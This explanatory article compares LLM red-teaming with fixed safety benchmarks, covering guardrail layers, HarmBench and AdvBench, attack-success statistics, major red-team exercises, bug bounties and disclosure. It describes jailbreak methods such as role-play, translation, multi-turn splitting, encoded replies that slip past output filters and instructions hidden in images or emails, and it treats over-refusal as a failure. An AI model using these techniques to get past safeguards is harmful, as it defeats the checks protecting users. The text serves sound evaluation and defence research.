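# Red-teaming language models and the limits of safety benchmarks built on plain requests

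## Guardrails, safety benchmarks and red-teaming explained

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can explain chemistry or write software can also help someone make a poison or break into a network, so companies set rules about what help their models may give and build in guardrails to enforce those rules. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

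Developers and outside testers check guardrails in two main ways. A fixed benchmark is a set of test prompts that researchers write in advance and send unchanged to every model. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and produce scores that are comparable across models. Critics object that most benchmarks contain only open, one-time requests for harmful help, while a determined person will rephrase the request and try again. If the critics are right, a model could earn a nearly perfect safety score and still give harmful help to anyone patient enough to keep trying.

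### Where guardrails act

Some guardrails are built into the model. After a model has learned to produce text, developers train it further to recognise and decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a model-level defence, along with system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation) and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks. System-level defences leave the model unchanged and add other software around it.

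The most common system-level defence is a filter. An input filter checks the user's message and an output filter checks the reply, and either can block the exchange. The filter is often a language model trained as a classifier, which sorts text into allowed and forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first generation of input and output classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, meaning user input meant to get past a model's guardrails, from 86% to 4.4%. Filters still have known gaps. A model whose safety training has already failed may write its answer in a coded form that the output filter misses, and a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages that look innocent one at a time. To address the second gap, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters take the conversation history into account. It also recommends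 monitors that work on the model's internal signals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These monitors can flag an unsafe reply before the dangerous part appears, and in many cases they are harder to get around than filters that check only text.

Account monitoring works more slowly. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes staff and software that look for patterns across many conversations, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, shows up only in aggregate. The company can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists similar layers. It adds that accounts the company judges higher-risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, so the same request may get different replies from two accounts.

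Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the others. Attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Anyone reading a test result needs to know which layers were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports jailbreak tests of the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. Mazeika and colleagues also limited their main comparison to model-level defences, arguing that a fair test of a filter needs attacks designed for that filter. Such results can make the finished product look weaker than it is, which is the opposite of the error the critics allege.

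### One request through a fixed benchmark

Suppose a user asks outright for help cheating people out of money, a harmful request in the category of fraud. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops shared tests for the AI industry, has a safety benchmark called AILuminate, whose published protocol shows what happens to such a request.

The testing software sends each prompt, exactly as its author wrote it, to the system under test and stores the reply. It then passes the prompt and reply to a judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model. Here the judge is a language model, and it labels each reply "violating" or "non-violating". The score is the share of non-violating replies across 1,200 prompts in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons turns that score into a grade by comparing it with the scores of a group of reference systems.

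This procedure stays the same whatever the model replies. If the model refuses the fraud request, the refusal counts as one more non-violating response, and nobody asks again.

### The same request in a red-teaming session

A red-teamer keeps trying after the model refuses. The tester might recast the fraud request as role-play, translate it, or approach it in stages over a longer conversation, using each reply to help decide what to change next. The session ends when the model gives harmful help or the tester runs out of time, money or ideas. If the model refuses eight times and complies on the ninth attempt, the tester records a failure, even though the same model would have passed the benchmark on that request.

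An adaptive attacker is a tester who changes each new attempt based on the model's earlier replies. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated adaptive attackers. When an attacker was allowed *n* attempts, the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all *n*.

The company also ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which attacker programs had written to defeat its older models. A benchmark can therefore be fixed and still consist of disguised requests rather than plain ones. When a model does worse in red-teaming than on a benchmark, the cause may be the disguise, the repeated and adaptive attempts, or both, and a good experiment has to separate their effects.

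### What "benign input" can mean

Describing the input in safety benchmarks as "benign" or "polite", as critics sometimes do, conflates three things.

Some safety tests use harmless everyday prompts, such as a question about a recipe or a tax form, to measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *JailbreakBench* (2024), for instance, matches each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so that a model cannot do well on both halves by reacting to alarming keywords. Without such tests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score despite being useless.

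A plain request asks for something harmful openly, without disguising the request or repeatedly pressing the model to comply. Mazeika and colleagues test this under the name "Direct Request", using the description of the harmful act itself as the prompt. AILuminate's 1,200 baseline prompts are also meant to represent a user who is not trying to trick the system.

The last is a courteous tone, which has no fixed connection to either of the others. A user can ask for help with fraud rudely or politely, and the request is equally undisguised.

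Most fixed safety benchmarks use plain requests, and the claim that benchmarks overstate safety is about these. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader concern. It reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that the designers had defined beforehand. The review includes bias tests and fixed lists of jailbreaks, so the 81% figure is not specific to plain-request benchmarks. But the paper's diagnosis also applies to them: people report a benchmark score as a measure of safety in general, when it measures resistance to specific prompts.

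### Attack success rate and safe rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having drawn out harmful output. Mazeika and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here *y* is the harmful behaviour the tester wants, *x₁* to *x_N* are the N prompts aimed at it, *f(xᵢ)* is the model's response to prompt *xᵢ*, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The safe rate is the share of responses that a judge counts as not breaking the safety rules. If one judge applies one standard to the same responses, the two rates add up to 100%.

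Suppose a tester sends 200 plain requests and the judge marks 6 replies as harmful. The attack success rate is 3% and the safe rate is 97%. The tester then disguises the same 200 requests, and the judge marks 50 replies as harmful, so the attack success rate is 25% and the safe rate is 75%. The safe rate has dropped by 22 percentage points, a difference that *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) calls the Resilience Gap.

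Researchers use "attack success rate" to mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 20 requests. Exactly one attempt succeeds for 10 of the requests, and none succeed for the other 10. The attacker has succeeded in 10 of 200 attempts, or 5%, but has obtained harmful help with 10 of 20 requests, or 50%.

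Benchmarks also need a rule for what counts as a success. In HarmBench, a reply counts if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote contains errors. Without that rule, an incompetent model would look safe. Judges do not always agree on such cases, which adds uncertainty to every success rate.

### Prompt injection and capability tests

Tests of indirect prompt injection produce figures that are easy to confuse with those for harmful requests from users. Goel and colleagues, following a draft international standard, treat jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, which means giving a system instructions that get around the limits its designers set. In a jailbreak, the user supplies the instructions. They can also arrive in a web page or document that the model reads while working for an innocent user, who is then the likely victim. OpenAI calls this indirect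 prompt injection and tests it separately. On 1,810 such attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures help show whether a model can safely read untrusted text, but they are poor evidence of how it would answer a user who wants help with a crime.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and testers often turn off the guardrails to run them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge and skills in biology with the production classifiers disabled, and for some tasks it used a "helpful-only" version without the usual biological restrictions. A high score on such a test shows how much an attacker could gain if the guardrails failed, but the test doesn't measure how often they fail.

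### AdvBench and HarmBench

Much of the research on guardrails relies on two older sets of prompts. One is AdvBench, which comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automated attacks. The researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions and 100 harmful statements by hand, then used a language model without safety training to write the rest, which made up most of the set. In each round, they showed the model five randomly chosen examples and had it produce ten new ones. The version that later studies use has 520 prompts, most of them short commands to do something plainly illegal or dangerous.

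The HarmBench team worked more by hand. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, and several of them used it as a guide in writing 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, among them cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, and misinformation. Images accompany 110 of the behaviours. The other 400 are text, and these are the ones in common use:

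- 200 "standard" behaviours, which the team modelled on AdvBench and on the prompts from a 2023 red-teaming competition
- 100 "contextual" behaviours, each with a passage of background that the request refers to
- 100 requests for copyrighted text

The team added the contextual behaviours partly because a search engine could already satisfy many of the older prompts. In a small check, one author tried 20 requests from each set on Google and could satisfy half of the AdvBench requests but none of the contextual ones.

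Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench as a framework for comparing attacks. They used its list of behaviours as input to 18 red-teaming methods, the simplest of which was Direct Request, and ran these against 33 models and defences. Someone who sends the 400 descriptions to a model unchanged and reports how many it refused is using the list as a plain-request benchmark and omitting most of what the framework was built to do.

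Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, still list AdvBench among thirteen public prompt sets for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. Later sets that reuse the original prompts can inherit any faults in their wording.

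Scores on some older tests are no longer informative. OpenAI describes its earlier standard safety evaluations as "relatively saturated", meaning that its models score too near the top for the results to separate them, and it now reports on harder conversations drawn from real use. Such high scores could mean that the guardrails have become very good or that the questions were easy to recognise, so it is unclear how well a good score on plain requests predicts a model's behaviour under attack.

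## How a red-teaming exercise is organised

In a fixed benchmark, nearly every decision is made before testing begins, but the organisers of a red-teaming exercise have more left to decide. They choose who attacks, which version of the model the attackers get, how long they have, and what they must show to prove a failure. Different choices can produce a different verdict on the same model, so readers learn little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a product unless the company also explains how.

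### The first large exercises

Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first detailed accounts of doing the same to language models. The researchers hired 324 crowd workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At each turn, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a failure. They then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attempts and, by their own account, succeeded in about 35% of them.

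In earlier work with a fixed set of prompts, Anthropic had found that showing a model 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made it less toxic. But against the crowd workers, models prepared this way did no better than models with almost no preparation. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a live conversation. That is plausible, but the two studies also measured harm differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the attackers.

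The crowdworkers missed some kinds of attack. About 50 people produced 80% of the attempts, and some of them reused the same template repeatedly because Mechanical Turk paid them by the conversation. None of the crowdworkers asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful role-play attacks that were missing from the crowd's data.

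A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had replaced the human attackers with a program. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it whenever a reply was offensive. In the most aggressive version the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word, because training had settled on one line of questioning that worked. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that an automated attacker has found many different weaknesses.

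Programs and people also wrote different kinds of questions. Paid human adversaries wrote a comparison set in which 36% of the questions were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% in the program's first batch and at most 19% for the versions trained by reward. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods find different failures and that developers should use both.

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming exercise. The 2,244 participants each took a 50-minute slot to attack a randomly chosen chatbot, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. They produced more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024),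 the most successful techniques, such as asking for a story, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use of a chatbot. The results could not be used to rank the models because replies were not labelled by company, and because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection.

The following year's event was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. To win a large prize, hackers now had to show that a model failed systematically, rather than find a single prompt that produced a bad reply.

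Companies and governments have since made the work more continuous. Microsoft has moved from manual testing to testing with extensive software support. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and its American counterpart jointly test the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced that a temporary reward scheme would become a standing private programme. The company also doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

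### Planning: the threat model and the rules

Security organisations have begun to standardise the process. OWASP, a non-profit known for its guides to software security, sets out eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026): planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of these terms come from attacks on computer networks, and AI companies describe much the same work in plainer language.

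Red teams start with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), recommends first asking what damage a product could do where people will use it, then working backwards to how someone might cause it. With an assistant that summarises email, the damage might be stolen data, and a scammer might cause it by hiding an instruction in a message.

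A threat model also saves effort by ruling out unnecessary tests. Larger models can often read encoded text, so an attacker might hide a request by encoding it. Testers don't need to try this on a small model that can't decode the text.

Next the organisers need a policy that defines a violation. Ganguli and colleagues let their workers decide what "harmful" meant. Three reviewers later rated a sample of 1,000 attempts, and their agreement on which ones had succeeded was poor to fair. A written policy helps, but testers regularly find behaviour that no policy covers. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues explain that in such cases the company has to decide whether it wants a new rule before anyone can judge whether the behaviour is a violation.

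### Access, budget and recruitment

OpenAI can choose among several versions of a system to red-team. Testing an early model without safety measures shows what it can do and helps the company judge the underlying risk, but reveals little about the safety of the finished product. A later version with refusal training and filters is closer to what users will get, though it may still lack account monitoring and enforcement. Only the released product has all the safeguards, but the public is already using it by then.

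Direct access through code lets testers send thousands of prompts automatically, while the ordinary chat window shows more closely what a member of the public would experience. Some outside testers get much more access, as when Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers with that information can look for weak points directly, so their success shows that a weakness exists but not how soon an ordinary attacker would find it.

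Every exercise also has limits on time, attempts and money. A DEF CON visitor with 50 minutes could not attempt what a salaried team can do in a month. Ahmad and colleagues say their own form of testing is so expensive and slow that smaller organisations may not be able to use it at scale.

Organisers recruit red-teamers to suit the threat model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. People with other job titles also do red-teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in China, included dedicated red-teamers, outsourced staff, university researchers, product managers, and engineers who did red-teaming alongside other tasks.

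### Attack, triage and reproduction

A company looking for unfamiliar risks may give testers little more than a description of the model and freedom to explore. For a narrower test, it can specify the subject, the threat model and the format of the report. OpenAI asks testers to save each prompt and reply, name the type of harm, rate the risk and explain the rating.

Academic researchers have developed attacks that use a model's internal calculations to work out what text to add to a prompt, but these typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simpler techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. In one Microsoft test, a model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions were inside a picture.

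Reviewers must then decide which findings are real. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage at the 2024 DEF CON event, where 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports in two days. Reviewers asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's published documentation. The paper compares the task to 200 small peer reviews. To cope, the reviewers started with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage.

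The usual problem was that the hacker had only one bad reply. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single failure may be a rare accident or a sign of something systematic. The organisers first offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a general flaw. Participants submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer objected to the change, then demonstrated systematic failures and left with $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the event paid out.

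Software recorded every prompt and reply, so hackers could not claim a general failure by reporting only the attempts that had worked. Such a record is useful in any red-teaming exercise because a success rate must also count the failed attempts.

The review also exposed a fault in the test system. The organisers had paired OLMo with a separate safety filter, WildGuard, which was supposed to block the answer when it detected a harmful request. In this set-up it only sent the request back to the model with an instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. A benchmark run on the model alone would not have caught the mistake.

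### Severity: Scale AI's cyber-misuse test

After confirming a finding, the team has to decide how serious it is. This is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and criminals use many of the same tools. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how the company Scale AI approaches the problem. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers that the work is necessary and needs specialists.

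Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They first judge what the user asked for, before reading the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't affect how malicious the request looks. Then they judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A working program brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to choose a target and doesn't have to write the program.

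The two scores together set the severity, from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium), so a model can give less help with a more harmful request before it fails. For example, if a model writes a working program that scans software for weaknesses, Scale treats this as a medium finding when the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one when the user named a victim.

The graders score what the user asked for and ignore any cover story, such as a claim to be a professional security tester. They also assess each conversation as a whole, because an attacker may split a job into pieces that look harmless separately.

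Scale also counts over-refusal as a failure. It writes requests on the same topic at four levels of risk and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Over-refusal matters more in cybersecurity than in most areas, because most people who ask for help with security are developers, students or defenders. If a model refuses to explain a common security tool, defenders lose that help, while attackers can use a more permissive model.

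In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and marked a violation when a reply was suited to an attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

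Although Scale presents these figures in a guide to red-teaming, they come from a fixed benchmark. Each prompt was a single message, so nobody pressed the model after a refusal, and the rule about assessing whole conversations had no effect. The benchmark is still more informative than a test of plain requests because its prompts included manipulative tactics. The results show large differences between models on the same prompts, but not how well the two best models would resist a persistent attacker.

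To make the exercise more realistic, Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, then having security experts examine what the models built.

### Repair, retest and disclosure

Finding a weakness and repairing it are often separate jobs. Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the teams behind each product develop the fixes. For its Phi-3 language models, the company ran several rounds of attack and repair. Each round needs new attacks as well as the old ones, since a repair can create a different weakness.

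British and American government institutes followed a similar pattern with Anthropic, attacking successive versions of the classifiers that protect Claude, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to disguise text from the filters, and Anthropic changed the system's design in response. Attacking successive versions gives stronger evidence of progress than a model's improved score on the attacks its developers had just used to repair it.

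Companies also turn the results into fixed tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protection against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate a larger set of prompts from the testers' examples, then checked automatically whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. A developer can rerun such a test with little effort after every update, but it only covers the kinds of weakness that someone has already found, and attackers will look for others.

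Outside researchers depend on the developer to act on what they report. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Even with its contacts, FAR.AI finds that companies dispute the severity of what it reports, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

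A public reporting scheme could also create considerable work for the company, which has to sort and manage the reports, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute warn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two bodies want developers to have sound security practices in place first because, as Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, a company without them might mishandle the reports it receives.

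Companies keep much of what they learn from red-teaming private. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They accept that red-teaming may be valuable when done in private, but argue that offering it as the answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater". Ganguli and colleagues had already pointed out that organisations have an incentive not to publish their red-team data, because it may reveal embarrassing things about their own systems.

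### What each kind of attacker finds and misses

The choice of attackers strongly affects which failures turn up. Organisations often combine several of these forms.

| Form | Good at finding | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Faults in how the parts of a product fit together, and new kinds of harm | Permanent specialist staff | Problems outside the team's expertise |
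| Contracted subject experts | Whether a technical answer would really help someone cause harm | Experts' fees and time | Failures that appear only after a very large number of attempts |
| Crowd workers | Many everyday kinds of offensive or harmful reply | At least $60,000 in pay for the study by Ganguli and colleagues, and over ten times that with engineering and computing | Specialist harms |
| Public competition | Ideas from a wide range of people | Event staff, prizes and intensive review | Attacks that need weeks of work |
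| Bug bounty | Rare but serious weaknesses | Up to $50,000 for one finding at OpenAI | Anything outside the rules of the scheme |
| Automated attacker or scanner | Large numbers of failures, and how often each occurs | Computing time and setting up | Harms that its classifier can't recognise |

Subject experts are hard to replace with language models or crowd workers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models adequate for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical or biological weapons. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their crowd workers knew enough chemistry to recognise dangerous instructions. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because people will need more knowledge to assess the answers of more capable models.

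Experts can red-team a model part-time. *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) describes a session at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute for 42 invited people from medicine, computing and security. Working in four mixed teams, they spent two hours trying to extract copyrighted material from a model. A session that short can find a weakness, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model has none.

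Competitions show how widely attackers differ. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 217 participants. One of the organisers was HackerOne, a company that runs security testing programmes for clients. About 98% of participants completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Going by their own attempts, most participants would have called that final system secure, even though others had broken it.

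The exact wording of a bounty's rules determines which findings win the prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make the model answer all five preset biology questions, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. A researcher who needed a different prompt for each question would have found a serious weakness but could have received at most a smaller, discretionary award. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that OpenAI admits people only by application, makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and doesn't explain which submissions it has rejected. An unclaimed prize could mean that the model is robust, that few capable people tried, or that the rules were too narrow.

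Some companies have paid nothing for jailbreaks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers. Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, while Google's scheme covered several kinds of attack on models but excluded jailbreaks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no scheme.

Automated tools make testing available to organisations that could not afford a red team. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces NVIDIA's open-source scanner, garak, to developers who want to test a chatbot on hardware they already own. Microsoft's PyRIT, also open source, can produce variations of a prompt, run multi-step attacks and score the replies. Running an attack many times also gives an estimate of how often it works. But a scanner that sends the same prepared prompts regardless of the replies is still a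 fixed benchmark.

### Why Microsoft separates red-teaming from benchmarking

By October 2024 Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from them, and the third is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

They first argue that a benchmark can measure only harms that its designers have already thought of. When a model gains a new ability, the red team may need to work out what harm it could cause before anyone can write a test for it. For example, Microsoft's team wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams by itself. They connected one to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and showed that it could conduct a spoken scam from start to finish. A list of written requests about fraud would not have tested that combination.

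The second argument is that risks depend on context. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake could do far more damage. Some failures don't involve the model at all. In a video-processing product, the team found an outdated software component that let an attacker reach private parts of the company's system, a flaw that no set of prompts to the model would have exposed.

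Harm can also come without an attacker. Microsoft's testers play hostile users and also ordinary ones, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when the user never sought it than when an attacker forced the system to produce it. Jailbreak research and benchmarks made only of harmful requests don't cover such cases.

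These are good reasons to do both kinds of test, and the paper says they complement each other because benchmarks are better for comparing models and red-team findings can inspire new benchmarks. But the two overlap more than the slogan suggests. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team wrote a set of prompts, sent each one 50 times and counted the results, as in a benchmark. The paper relies on the company's own case studies and doesn't measure how many serious failures a good benchmark would have missed.

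Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that no one can guarantee a model will never produce harmful output. They borrow a more realistic aim from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack take more effort and money than the attacker's gain would justify. By that standard, a report that a tester broke the model is incomplete unless it includes how much time, skill and money the attack took.

### Who requires or recommends adversarial testing

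Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of evaluating them. The Act presumes a model carries such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold meant to capture the most capable models. Sending a model only a list of plain requests would probably not count as adversarial testing. But the article doesn't specify how many attempts testers must make, what access they need or how much they should spend, and companies can use their own staff.

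OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the Act. The company also uses its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power and, according to OpenAI, may go further than the law requires.

The United States has no equivalent general duty at the federal level. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming and instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other commitments are voluntary. OpenAI's *Safety update*, published during the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, lists internal and external testing before release among the company's regular practices. OpenAI gives a similar account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme through which companies describe their own safety measures.

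Governments and industry bodies also publish advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute issued a guide to red-teaming in 2024. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) urged the British government to encourage red-teaming and bug bounties, both of which the company sells.

### Protecting testers and handling dangerous findings

Red-teamers spend their working hours thinking like abusers and reading what a model produces in reply. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental-health support. Microsoft wants its testers to be able to stop when they need to.

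In its 2022 study, Anthropic warned workers about the material and let them choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. The company paid them by the hour so that they wouldn't feel pressure to meet a quota, and kept in daily contact through a shared chat channel. In a voluntary survey, the reviewers' average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is encouraging, but only 15 people took part, and those who found the work distressing may have been less likely to stay and answer.

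Independent testers also face legal risk. Conventional security researchers spent decades building a culture in which they can report a flaw without fear of prison. McGregor and colleagues argue that weak protection for researchers and a lack of proper reporting channels have held back AI testing. HackerOne also asks for strong protection for people who test systems in good faith.

Even a well-run exercise can produce dangerous findings. A little-known jailbreak becomes more useful to criminals once it circulates, and Ahmad and colleagues advise strict control over who sees such findings. But if findings stay completely secret, other developers can't use them to fix their own models. Anthropic had to decide whether to publish its 38,961 attacks, which could help researchers build better safety classifiers but could also help someone train a deliberately harmful model. After consulting academics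 and people at three other companies, it removed what looked like personal information and published the rest. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum.

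## What a clean test result can prove statistically

A clean result is a test run with no harmful output. The model may be safe, or it may be unsafe but happen not to fail on the prompts it received. The result alone can't distinguish these cases, but a short calculation shows how often an unsafe model would produce a clean result by chance.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs does this calculation for eight widely used test suites. Kaur accepts much of the criticism of safety benchmarks but does not agree that they are close to worthless. A clean result can be strong evidence against a common kind of harm and almost no evidence against a rare one. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. Medical researchers have used the core of it since 1983.

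### How often an unsafe model looks clean

Let *p* be the harm rate, the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to a prompt of the kind in the test. The chance of a safe reply to one prompt is then 1 − *p*. If the prompts are independent, so that the result on one gives no hint about the next, the chances multiply:

P(no harm in *n* prompts) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1 in 100 prompts would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. That rises to 59% for a model that fails on 1 in 1,000, and 95% for one that fails on 1 in 10,000. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful questions, a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 would finish without a failure 73% of the time.

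The harm rate in this formula applies only to requests like those in the test. A model that refuses every plain request but complies with half of all disguised ones would pass a plain-request benchmark of any size. So the formula describes the best case for a benchmark, in which future users send requests like the test prompts.

### The upper bound after zero failures

The same formula gives a limit on how unsafe a model with a clean result could plausibly be. The usual approach is to find the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

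(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, this gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite Kaur examined, it gives 0.14%.

Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* cases without a complication, the 95% upper bound on the complication rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Another paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to every practising surgeon, because a new technique with no deaths so far may still be unsafe. For AdvBench, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%, almost the same as the exact answer.

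Here, "95% confidence" means that a model with a harm rate of 0.57% or more would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this particular model's rate is lower. Even a rate of 0.57% would mean 5,700 harmful replies for every million requests of that kind.

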